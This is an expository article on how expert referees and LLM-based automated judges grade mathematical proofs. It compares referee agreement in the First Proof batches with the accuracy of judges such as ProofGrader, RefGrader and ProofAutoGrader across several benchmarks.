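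The supplement to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists 100 individual recommendations, about three per referee. For 30 of the 39 solutions, all the referees chose the same class. They split on the other nine:

| Problem | System | Recommendations | Decision | Main issue in the editors' summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ProofCouncil | Flawless, minor | Minor | Obscure wording and a misleading outline |
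| 1 | Moonshot | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor | Missing citations |
| 1 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Flawless, minor | Minor | Missing citations |
| 4 | ProofCouncil | Major, reject | Reject | Real progress, but no complete proof |
| 7 | ProofCouncil | Flawless, flawless, minor | Flawless | Unusual terminology |
| 7 | Moonshot | Minor, minor, major | Minor | Excessive length and an undefined term |
| 7 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Flawless, minor, minor | Flawless | Method of computation not stated |
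| 7 | Momus | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor | Incorrect notation |
| 8 | ProofCouncil | Major, major, reject | Reject | False citations for a central claim |

According to the editors' summary, all the referees asked for minor revisions to the Moonshot and ChatGPT solutions to Problem 1, so the true number of splits may be seven.

Only one solution, Moonshot's to Problem 7, divided its referees between pass and fail. The editors considered its arguments correct but its writing below the standard for publication. It passed because a correct solution could not fail for bad writing alone.

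Of the 83 pairs of referees who read the same solution, 81 agreed on pass or fail. Since 44 of the 100 recommendations were passes, chance agreement is about 51% and kappa is about 0.95. On the exact class, 68 pairs agreed, which gives a kappa of about 0.73.

These figures are high, but many of the decisions were easy. Of the 22 solutions that failed, at least five included a statement that they were incomplete, and two others were attempted proofs of the opposite of the true answer. Nine of the 22 came from Momus, whose developers reported that timeouts had corrupted its run. The referees also specialized in the problem's subject and could consult one another, which judges in most grading studies cannot do.

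Referees who agreed on a verdict sometimes disagreed about the mathematics. When they asked for minor revisions, the record shows whether they had found a mathematical error or gap, or only a problem with citations. In 8 of the 17 solutions that passed, at least one referee found something in the mathematics to correct and at least one other did not. For example, one referee of Moonshot's solution to Problem 2 questioned a step that turned out to follow immediately from a textbook formula. These differences did not affect the verdicts, because a solution can pass with a small error, but they would matter when testing whether an automated judge finds the same errors as the experts.

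### What the referees disagreed about

Graders can see the same gap and weigh it differently, as the referees did with ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8. The solution presented a central claim as a known fact and cited two sources, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a long time working out how one might prove it, and agreed that a proof would take substantial work. Two recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection, so they disagreed about whether a solution with such a gap is worth saving.

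The two referees of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 4 disagreed about how to judge partial progress. The solution went beyond the published literature but stated clearly that it did not prove the result. One referee asked for major revisions, which suggests that the writer could still complete the paper, and the other rejected it.

On Problem 3, by contrast, all three referees accepted a partial answer from ProofCouncil. The task was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds, and even the contributors had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for two infinite families of values and disproved it for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. No one had a complete answer, so the referees could hardly require one. Momus proved the inequality for one of the families but wrongly conjectured that it fails for every other positive p, and both of its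 referees rejected the solution.

An unfamiliar method did not count against a solution if it worked. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 took a different route from the contributors' and proved a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees called it essentially flawless. All three rejected ChatGPT's solution to the same problem, which cited a theorem as if it held at every point, when it holds only at almost every point. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that distinction. The editors thought that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate, so a panel of good mathematicians from other fields might have split over the solution or passed it unanimously.

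The editors also went beyond counting votes. ChatGPT and Momus received the same set of recommendations on Problem 7, but the editors called ChatGPT's solution essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to Momus's. An automated judge that predicted the same class for both solutions would match the official decision on at most one of them.

### Why the best system scored "six or seven"

News reports differ on ProofCouncil's score. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported six out of ten. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported "six or seven" and explained that some answers were on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold" for passing.

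The published recommendations do not support that explanation for ProofCouncil. Referees unanimously recommended a pass for each of its six successful solutions and a fail for each of its three unsuccessful ones. Problem 6 is the doubtful case because errors on OpenAI's side lasted longer than the harness was programmed to wait. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model inside ProofCouncil, solved that problem essentially flawlessly on its own, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved Problem 6 without those errors.

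ProofCouncil solved six problems in the test and would have solved an estimated seven without the technical failure. First Proof appears to have used the estimate in October, when it described ProofCouncil's nine correct answers as two more than in the previous batch.

### A second panel, and more disputes

The pass mark was less stable when different people applied it. In *RMA*, a paper about their own research system, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had ten mathematicians grade the same four systems on the second batch without knowing which system was which. Solutions again passed if they were flawless or needed only minor revisions. The new panel passed seven of ProofCouncil's solutions, where First Proof's graders at Harvard had passed six. It passed three each from Moonshot and ChatGPT, where the Harvard graders had passed five each, and both panels passed one of Momus's. The new panel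 must therefore have failed at least two Moonshot solutions and two ChatGPT solutions that had passed at Harvard.

Differences in expertise, rather than in standards, could explain these changes. The Harvard panel had ten people for ten problems and at least three graders on each, so a typical member judged about three problems, probably not all in their own field. First Proof found three specialists for every problem. Whatever the reason for the changes, the Harvard graders had the same instructions and could talk to one another, so their near-perfect agreement overstates how closely two separate panels would agree.

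Zhao and colleagues also had at least three experts grade each of 56 solutions to First Proof's first batch, from February 2026, and recorded a solution as inconclusive if its graders were not unanimous. Seven solutions were inconclusive. Four of these came from GPT-5.2R, whose other six solutions were split evenly between right and wrong. The experts unanimously failed all 20 solutions from two systems built for general research tasks. Experts rarely disagree about hopeless solutions, so including many of them makes graders look more consistent than they are on plausible ones.

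Plausible solutions also take longer to check. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct solutions were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. A referee with two days to grade three such solutions may have to decide which steps to trust.

### Separate scores in the third batch

For its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof replaced its single overall recommendation with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to score the solutions. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, the correctness score ran from −1 to 1. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and a problem that a system declined to answer scored zero.

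Separate scores remove one source of confusion in the second batch, where 28 of the 100 recommendations were for minor revisions and 17 of those concerned only citations. Two referees could agree on all the mathematics but choose different classes because only one of them cared about credit. In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but First Proof reports that only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil solved nine and had adequate citations in seven, but a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

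First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gives the average score for each quality. Averages preserve some of the disagreement that a single verdict hides, but they can also hide it. If one referee gives a solution 1 and another gives it −1, the average is zero, the same as for a problem that the system declined. Readers need the individual scores to distinguish these cases.

The negative scores are meant to discourage guessing. If a right proof scored 1 and a wrong one −1, a system submitting a proof with probability p of being right would score p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. It should then submit only when it estimates that p is above 1/2. In the second batch, a wrong proof carried no penalty but still took up two or three referees' time.

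Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five. MerLean, an academic harness, declined none and solved four. If each right solution had scored 1, each wrong one −1 and each declined problem 0, Siege would have finished with 1 point and MerLean with −2. MerLean ranks ahead by number of problems solved, because that count treats a declined problem and a wrong proof alike. Readers who look only at the count therefore miss the new scale's reward for caution.

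The changes also make it impossible to combine the two batches meaningfully. Adding ProofCouncil's six passes in June to its nine in October gives 15 out of 20, but a June pass could include a mathematical error that the referee trusted others to fix, and no one has shown that such a solution would score 0.5 in October. ProofCouncil's missing Problem 6 counted as a failure in June, while the same blank in October would have scored zero, above any solution with a negative score. The October problems also allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight, and ProofCouncil ran on newer models. To isolate the effect of the scale, First Proof would have to mark the same solutions under both systems.

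### How closely an automated judge could agree with experts

When experts disagree because they overlook errors, an automated judge can agree with one expert more often than a second expert does. In the Open Proof Corpus, a second expert agreed with the first on 90.4% of proofs. If each expert erred independently on about 5% of proofs, a perfect judge would agree with a single expert on about 95%.

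Annotators' errors also limit the agreement a perfect judge can reach on marks out of seven. The two annotators in the study by Ospanov and colleagues had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76. Suppose that each of their marks was the solution's true mark plus an independent error, and that the marks are scaled so that each annotator's have a variance of 1. The true marks then have a variance of 0.76 and the errors 0.24. The average squared difference between an annotator's marks and those of a judge that always gave the true mark would be 0.24, compared with 0.76 + 1 = 1.76 if their marks were paired at random. The judge's QWK would be 1 − 0.24/1.76, or about 0.86. Against the average of both annotators' marks, where the errors partly cancel, it would be about 0.93.

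Differences in standards also limit how often a judge can agree with experts, however carefully it reads. If a quarter of mathematicians accept an argument and the rest reject it, as roughly happened in the study by Inglis and colleagues, no single verdict can match more than three quarters of them. The limit is lower on a finer scale. A judge that reproduced every editorial decision in First Proof's second batch would match 99 of the 100 recommendations on pass or fail, but only 89 on the exact class. To test a judge fairly, evaluators therefore have to report how often the experts agree with one another on the same solutions and scale, and tell the judge which standard to apply.

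A worse judge can also agree with experts more often than a better one. Suppose again that 4% of proofs in the Open Proof Corpus had flaws that every expert missed, and that each expert also erred independently on about 5% of the rest. A perfect judge would catch the hidden flaws and so agree with a single expert only about 91% of the time. A judge that missed the same flaws but made no other mistakes would agree about 95% of the time. To tell which judge is better, we need proofs whose flaws are known independently of the experts' verdicts.

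## How an automated judge turns a proof into a mark

An automated judge gives a language model the problem, the solution and grading instructions. The prompt may also include a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. The model works through the solution and returns a mark, usually with a written assessment and a list of errors. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its developers consider it a reasonable proxy for experts but based all their main results on expert marks.

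### One proof, four sets of inputs

Suppose a judge has to mark the flawed tree induction. A short scheme for that problem might be:

| Points | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Prove the case n = 1 |
| 3 | Prove that every tree with at least two vertices has a leaf |
| 2 | Take any tree on n + 1 vertices, remove a leaf, and show that a tree on n vertices remains |
| 1 | Apply the assumption and count the removed edge |

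A judge given only the problem and the solution must work out what the argument needs. Every line of the flawed proof is true, and any capable model can supply the missing fact that trees have leaves, so the judge may overlook the gap and give 6 or 7.

A reference solution makes the gap in the student's proof easier to see, because it includes a paragraph about longest paths that the proof lacks. But it doesn't include a point value for the omission, so one run of the judge might take off two points and another five.

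The marking scheme assigns points to each part of a proof. The flawed proof earns 1 point for the base case and 1 for the edge count, so it gets 2 out of 7. A judge with the scheme but no reference proof can look for a proof about leaves, but it must still decide unaided whether any proof it finds is valid. A judge with both can also compare the solution with a correct argument.

### The search behind ProofGrader

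Ma and colleagues measured these effects in 2025 on the 435 proofs in ProofBench. They tried six models as judges, each with four sets of inputs, and compared the marks with the experts'. The mean absolute errors, in points out of 7, were:

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
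| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The scheme helped every model more than the reference did. For o3, the reference alone cut the error by 0.35 points, the scheme alone by 0.61, and the two together by 0.72. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the differences between these two setups were well within the margins of error, but Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4o graded noticeably more generously when they also saw the reference.

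Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 gave proofs that the experts had marked 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many. It called one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With the reference solution and marking scheme, it found that a central inequality in the proof fails for some values and gave it 1. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the judge differed most, and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

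The marking scheme helps partly because the experts used the same one. When the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a new scheme for each problem from the same instructions, o3's error with both a reference and a scheme rose from 0.96 to 1.16. Compared with giving o3 the reference alone, the experts' scheme lowered the error by 0.37 points and the new one by only 0.17. About half of the improvement seems to come from learning how these particular graders divided up the points, which helps predict their marks but does little to establish whether a proof is valid.

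The wording of the instructions mattered less. Ma and colleagues compared a flexible version, which told the judge to credit valid alternatives to the steps in the scheme, with a strict version and a minimal one. o3 had the lowest error with the flexible version, 0.96 compared with 1.10 for the strict one. Gemini-2.5-Pro and o4-mini did better under strict instructions, probably because strictness offset their tendency to mark too generously.

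Splitting the work into stages had mixed results. In one design, the judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then used that list to choose a mark. This lowered o4-mini's marking error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. In another, the judge criticised its own first assessment before giving a final verdict, which made little difference to either model.

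The final design, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with a reference solution, a marking scheme and flexible instructions, then takes the median mark. Using the median of five runs instead of a single run reduced the average error from 0.98 to 0.93. The marking scheme alone produced a reduction about eleven times as large.

ProofGrader's mark still differed from the experts' by more than one point on 23% of the proofs, and was too high about as often as it was too low. It tended to give too high a mark to proofs that had the sections and lemmas suggested by the marking scheme, even if the central claim was false. It gave too low a mark to some solutions with a mistaken first attempt followed by a correct proof, because it counted the errors in the abandoned attempt, while the experts marked only the final argument.

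### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

Developers often need a judge to pick the best of several attempts, and a judge that gives imperfect marks can still do this well if it ranks the attempts correctly. To test ProofGrader on this task, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. The researchers then had ProofGrader choose one proof per problem and averaged the experts' marks for its choices.

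The proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 out of 7. Always choosing the proof the experts had marked highest would have averaged 4.62, while the choices of a judge that could only pass or fail a proof averaged 2.48. A pass/fail judge can't rank the proofs it passes, but the pass/fail judges in this test also had no marking scheme, so the coarser scale may explain only part of the difference.

ProofGrader also did better than methods that compare proofs in pairs, including a full tournament, which needs 120 comparisons for 16 proofs. But it had a reference solution and a marking scheme for every problem, which a developer looking for the best attempt at an unsolved problem would not have. The best proof available can also be wrong. Choosing the best one every time would have averaged 4.62, so for many problems none of the 16 proofs was complete.

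### How RefGrader derives a scheme

ProofGrader needs someone to supply a scheme. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, had the judge derive one from reference solutions as part of the grading. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout and collected several solutions to each problem from an online forum for contest mathematics. The system then works in five steps, each a separate call to the model:

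1. Group the reference solutions by method.
2. Find the group closest to the solution being marked.
3. Break that reference into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. Divide 7 points among them.
5. Look for errors, including contradictions with the reference, and mark the solution by the new scheme.

For the tree problem, the references might include the induction that removes a leaf and the argument that pairs every vertex except a root with an edge. A student who used the pairing would be graded with a scheme built around pairing, which would not require the proof to use a leaf. Since the grouping and the schemes don't depend on the student's work, the system can prepare them once per problem and reuse them.

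Mahdavi and colleagues tested RefGrader on two datasets. The first has 90 solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to problems from the IMO Shortlist, from which each year's contest problems are chosen. Evaluators marked these solutions from 1 to 4 and labelled the errors, and the researchers converted the marks to the 7-point scale. The second has 385 solutions by various models to the 2025 IMO and USAMO problems. MathArena's human judges marked these solutions from 0 to 7, and so many earned 0 that the researchers kept only about one in seven of the zeros.

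For comparison, the same model also marked each solution in one step, without references. Its mean absolute error on the MathArena solutions was 2.32 points. Giving every solution the experts' average mark would have produced a smaller error of 1.87 points.

Yet the one-step judge distinguished complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well. It erred at the lower end of the scale, almost never giving less than 3, even to solutions that had made no progress. A judge can pass or fail a proof by checking whether the argument works, but to give partial credit it must work out how the student's approach could be completed and how much is missing. A judge that can solve the problem only by another method may be unable to distinguish a nearly finished attempt from a dead end.

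The stages added by RefGrader brought its marks much closer to the experts':

| Method | Error, MathArena | QWK, MathArena | Error, Shortlist | QWK, Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no reference | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Closest reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Reference and derived scheme | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Scheme based on milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

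A milestone is an intermediate statement that a solution must reach, whatever method it uses. Giving more points for ideas harder to think of worked about as well as using milestones, but combining the two worked worse than either alone. As with ProofGrader, most of the improvement came from using a marking scheme. Here the judge wrote its own scheme, so the benefit can't come only from using the same scheme as the experts.

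### When repeating the judgement helps

Suppose an automated judge grades a solution five times. The solution deserves 1 point, and the judge gives it 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6. The mean is 2, but the median and the most common mark are both 1, because neither depends on how far the 6 is from the other marks. If the judge instead gives 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3, the mean, the median and the most common mark are all 4, which is 3 points too high. Repeated grading reduces random errors but not errors that every run shares.

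The one-step judge in RefGrader's experiments consistently overrated weak solutions, an error of the second kind. Averaging repeated runs brought no consistent gain, which also suggests that RefGrader's advantage did not come merely from using more computation. But averaging four different versions of the workflow lowered the error on the Shortlist to 1.11, perhaps because the versions made different mistakes. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues also found only a small benefit from repetition. With a reference and scheme, a majority vote over 16 runs raised the average QWK by about 5% over one run. They had set the models to vary little between runs, which leaves less random error for a vote to remove.

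For pass/fail verdicts, evaluators can also choose how many judges must accept a proof for it to pass. Suppose that each of three judges accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of incorrect ones, and that their errors are independent. If two acceptances are enough, 97.2% of correct proofs and 10.4% of incorrect ones pass. If all three judges must accept, the figures fall to 72.9% and 0.8%. Requiring unanimity therefore reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Requiring it across repeated runs of a single judge is a form of pessimistic aggregation.

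### Three inexpensive judges against frontier models

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) tested both rules on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 olympiad solutions with expert marks. The study compared three inexpensive open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge had a reference solution but no marking scheme for the individual problem. It had to give a mark of 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

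On a sample of 200 solutions, the results were:

| Judge | Same verdict as expert | Kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three inexpensive models | 85.5% | 0.67 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
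| Failing every solution | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were no worse than either frontier model, within a margin of five percentage points. The sample is too small to rank the top models. When Grayzel ran the inexpensive models on all 1,000 solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook GPT-OSS-120B, and Gemma-4-31B, otherwise the weakest of the three, came first on ProofBench. The frontier models were slightly better at ranking the 200 solutions by quality, so they may still be preferable for awarding partial credit.

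The experts had passed 341 of the full 1,000 solutions and failed 659. Grayzel's precision and recall figures imply these counts:

| Judge or rule | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 325 | 183 | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 303 | 120 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 277 | 63 | 19% |
| Majority | 311 | 107 | 26% |
| Unanimity | 265 | 45 | 15% |

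Compared with the majority vote, unanimity prevented 62 false acceptances and caused 46 more false rejections. Grayzel noticed its advantage during the analysis and predicted that it would beat the majority vote on the 600 solutions not yet used to explore the rules. The two rules tied on overall agreement, but unanimity again accepted fewer wrong proofs. The increase in false rejections was larger on ProofBench, where unanimity rejected 41% of the right proofs and the majority vote rejected 18%. Unanimity therefore suits a developer who can discard good proofs, but not a teacher marking an exam.

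If the three models had made their mistakes independently, all three would have accepted the same wrong proof about 3 times in the 659, but they did so 45 times. Some of the excess comes from the marking scale. The experts had given 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or a 5, marks that the judges were not allowed to use, so a judge that rounded up to 6 passed a proof that the experts had narrowly failed. The other 13 had expert marks of 3 or less. Grayzel also had GPT-5.5 mark 25 of the 45 again without seeing the earlier marks, and it agreed with the judges on 10, so some of the experts' verdicts may be debatable.

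### Does a reference reward resemblance?

One objection to reference solutions is that they may lead a judge to overrate copies of the official outline and underrate new methods. Human graders run the same risk when they apply a scheme too strictly. A judge that applied the tree problem's scheme literally would give the correct pairing argument almost no marks, because the argument has no base case and never removes a leaf.

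The evidence supports the first half of the objection better than the second. ProofGrader did overrate proofs that followed the scheme's outline but relied on a false central claim. But if references mainly caused judges to punish unfamiliar methods, o3 should have given good proofs lower marks when it had a reference. On proofs that the experts had marked 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points more with the reference and scheme than without them. Its instructions were to put mathematical validity first and to match each step of an alternative proof to the part of the scheme that serves the same purpose. In the tree problem, for example, showing that the pairing uses every edge exactly once could earn the points for the leaf and its removal.

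A judge could mark a few unusual proofs harshly with little effect on its average over all good proofs. A direct test would have the same judge mark correct proofs by unusual methods, with and without a reference. The expert marks used in the test would also need to be free of bias against unusual methods. *QEDBench* offers a model for this, because its evaluators graded whether the solver's chosen approach was sound and gave full credit for complete proofs by new methods.

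References can also make a judge's grading worse if it cannot follow them. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, the reference and marking scheme raised QWK by 0.06 on average, but GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B graded worse with them. These smaller models often failed to follow the reference and invented material in their assessments.

Outside proofs, a reference solution can matter more than a detailed marking scheme. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested judges on computer-science exams. Removing the reference solution raised Gemini Flash-Lite's average error from 3.34 to 4.13 points and moved its marks from an average of 1.78 points too low to 3.30 too high. Removing the breakdown of points changed the error very little. Exam answers are perhaps easier than proofs to compare with a reference solution, because there are fewer ways to write them.

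### Judging without a reference

A new theorem may have no reference proof, and a marking scheme is hard to write without one. The judge then has to decide what the argument needs, and it can again miss gaps by filling them in itself.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) studied judges under this condition in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, using olympiad proofs with expert marks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right proofs a judge accepts and the share of wrong proofs it rejects, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times. In Grayzel's study, where judges had references, the best inexpensive models showed no such deficit. The two studies used different models and data, but Grayzel's explanation that a reference partly substitutes for a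 stronger model is plausible.

Naik and colleagues found that judges often accepted flawed proofs by repeating the faulty reasoning or inventing the missing argument. One of their prompts makes use of the second tendency by having the judge repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. For the tree induction, a judge would have to write out the missing argument about leaves, which would make the gap explicit.

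No single prompt caught every error, and very strict ones rejected many correct proofs. The researchers therefore combined twelve calls to the same model, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the twelve calls accepted it. On ProofBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Evaluators of research proofs also try to show what the judge itself added to a proof. The audit prompt in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) requires the judge to restate the exact claim, list the decisive steps it has checked and name the earliest decisive failure. The judge must also list any minor details it filled in, and separate the facts it verified from those stated in the proof without support. *QED* (2026), a system for open problems, checks the exact statement of each cited theorem against its source, because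 models often misquote theorems or make them up. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof as self-contained pieces and check each one separately.

A different approach is to test whether a solution is useful. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a model a proposed solution as a worked example, then ask it related questions whose answers are known. They score the solution by how often the model answers correctly, on the theory that a sound method should carry over to similar problems. With GPT-OSS-120B, the top-scoring solution was correct for 76.3% of research-level problems, compared with 67.2% when the same model judged the solutions directly.

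The method needs related questions with known answers. Mathematicians had to write these for this study, and they may not exist for a new problem. The method also ranks solutions without establishing that the best one is right. Son and colleagues found that it was better than ordinary judges at marking down solutions that skip steps without justification, but it would probably miss some omissions. For example, the flawed tree induction would help a model count the edges of other trees just as much as a complete proof would.

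## How closely automated judges match experts

Researchers use automated judges to compare AI systems and to decide whether a particular proof is right. A judge can compare systems well even if it is bad at judging single proofs, because its mistakes partly cancel out in an average. A high correlation between a judge's average marks and the experts' is therefore weak evidence that its mark on any one proof is correct.

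### How wrong marks can give the right ranking

Suppose two AI systems each write five proofs, which experts and a judge mark out of 7:

| | Experts' marks | Judge's marks | Average, experts | Average, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 7, 7, 0, 7, 1 | 7, 1, 6, 7, 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| System B | 0, 1, 7, 0, 0 | 6, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The judge's average scores exactly match the experts'. But if 6 is the passing score, the judge misclassifies four of the ten proofs, accepting one worthless proof and rejecting one perfect proof from each system.

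Errors rarely cancel this neatly, but they cancel better over more proofs. If the judge's mark is typically 3 points off, and its errors are independent and average zero, the average mark over 30 proofs will typically be off by 3/√30, or about 0.55 points. That is accurate enough to separate a system that averages 4 from one that averages 2.

Averaging a judge's marks over many proofs doesn't remove errors that all the marks share. A judge that gives every system one point too many still ranks them correctly, and its correlation with the experts stays the same. But a judge that overrates a polished style will overrate the systems that write that way, however many proofs it marks, and this can distort the ranking. MathArena used a jury of models and human review for the 2026 USAMO because, as *Beyond Benchmarks* explains, judges' biases can make comparisons between models unreliable. The paper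 also warns that proof contests are too small to rank models reliably in any case.

### Averages and single proofs in IMO-Bench

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports 2025 results from both kinds of test. Its benchmark suite, IMO-Bench, includes 60 olympiad proof problems, 30 basic and 30 advanced. Experts and an automated grader, ProofAutoGrader, marked solutions by 14 public models. The Pearson correlation between their average marks, which is 1 when the averages lie on a rising straight line, was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

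The wide range of ability among the models probably raised the correlation. On the advanced problems, the experts' scores ran from 2.9% to 65.7%, and all but two models scored below 25%, so distinguishing the top two from the rest was enough to produce much of the correlation. On 170 internal systems that the developers had built while preparing for the 2025 IMO, the correlation on the advanced problems fell to 0.87. This lower figure is probably the better guide for developers, who often need to compare versions of one system that differ only slightly.

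The 840 solutions by public models fell into four classes: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. ProofAutoGrader most often confused "partial" with "incorrect". The grading guide gives partial solutions 1 point and incorrect ones 0, so these mistakes barely change an average score.

IMO-GradingBench tests judges on single proofs, using 1,000 expert-marked solutions to the advanced problems. The solutions fall into four classes of roughly equal size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Judges saw only the problem and the solution. The most accurate, o3, chose the right class for 54.0% of solutions, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model inside ProofAutoGrader. Gemini Deep Think chose the right class less often than o3 but had the smallest mean absolute error, about 1.3 points out of 7.

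Averaging does not explain the whole difference between 0.93 and 44.3%, because ProofAutoGrader also had a reference solution and grading guidelines. The developers mention both explanations but did not test them separately. In August 2026 Grayzel gave newer judges a reference solution and measured rank correlation, which compares only the order of the marks, on single proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.72 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.71. These figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that much of the difference remains when a judge has a reference solution.

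Both agreed with the experts on pass or fail about 85% of the time, but choosing between two verdicts is easier than choosing among four classes. On solutions with planted flaws, Ospanov and colleagues found that no judge agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with one another.

Marking an almost correct solution as correct changes an average by only a point or so, but a reader who wants a finished proof ends up with one that contains an error. In *Hyperagents* (2026), ProofAutoGrader classed 98 "almost correct" solutions as correct and 27 as incorrect. An automatic search produced a replacement, BetterGrader, which cut the 98 to 70 and raised overall accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but recognised fewer of the fully correct solutions.

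ProofAutoGrader's developers give an example of a more serious error. A solution showed that x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4) and that 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt, then concluded that 8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt. This has the form "A ≥ B and A ≥ C, so B ≥ C", which fails for A = 10, B = 1 and C = 5. They found that ProofAutoGrader often misses plausible mistakes of this kind.

ProofAutoGrader could also be too harsh. One solution used an original method, but its main lemma omitted the condition that a certain segment has a fixed slope. The lemma follows immediately once the condition is restored, so the expert gave the solution 6 out of 7, but ProofAutoGrader treated the whole solution as wrong.

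### Seven judges on university proofs

*QEDBench* tests automated judges on 272 university problems in ten subjects, from differential equations to graph theory. Five AI models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Where possible, two experts independently marked the proofs for each problem, and a third settled disagreements. They gave each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. A proof with a small oversight could still get 0.9, but one with even a minor logical error could get no more than 0.75.

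Each problem had two rubrics. The expert rubric allowed standard graduate-level theorems and let a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric deducted marks for using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both, and the experts revised them. The experts then used only the expert rubric for marking, while seven AI judges marked every proof once with each rubric.

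Most of the judges were too generous overall. Under the expert rubric, the experts' average mark was 0.795, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.901, a bias of +0.106. The bias was +0.083 for Qwen 2.5 Max, +0.060 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and +0.035 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The summary of *QEDBench* gives much larger figures, including +0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick and +0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max, but according to the detailed results, these are for combinatorics alone.

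The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts, with 72.2%, but its pass rate conceals mistakes in both directions. The published rates imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 proofs, of which the experts passed 677 and failed 323:

| Judge | Proofs passed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
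| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 | 59 | 182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 | 83 | 211 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 | 17 | 259 |

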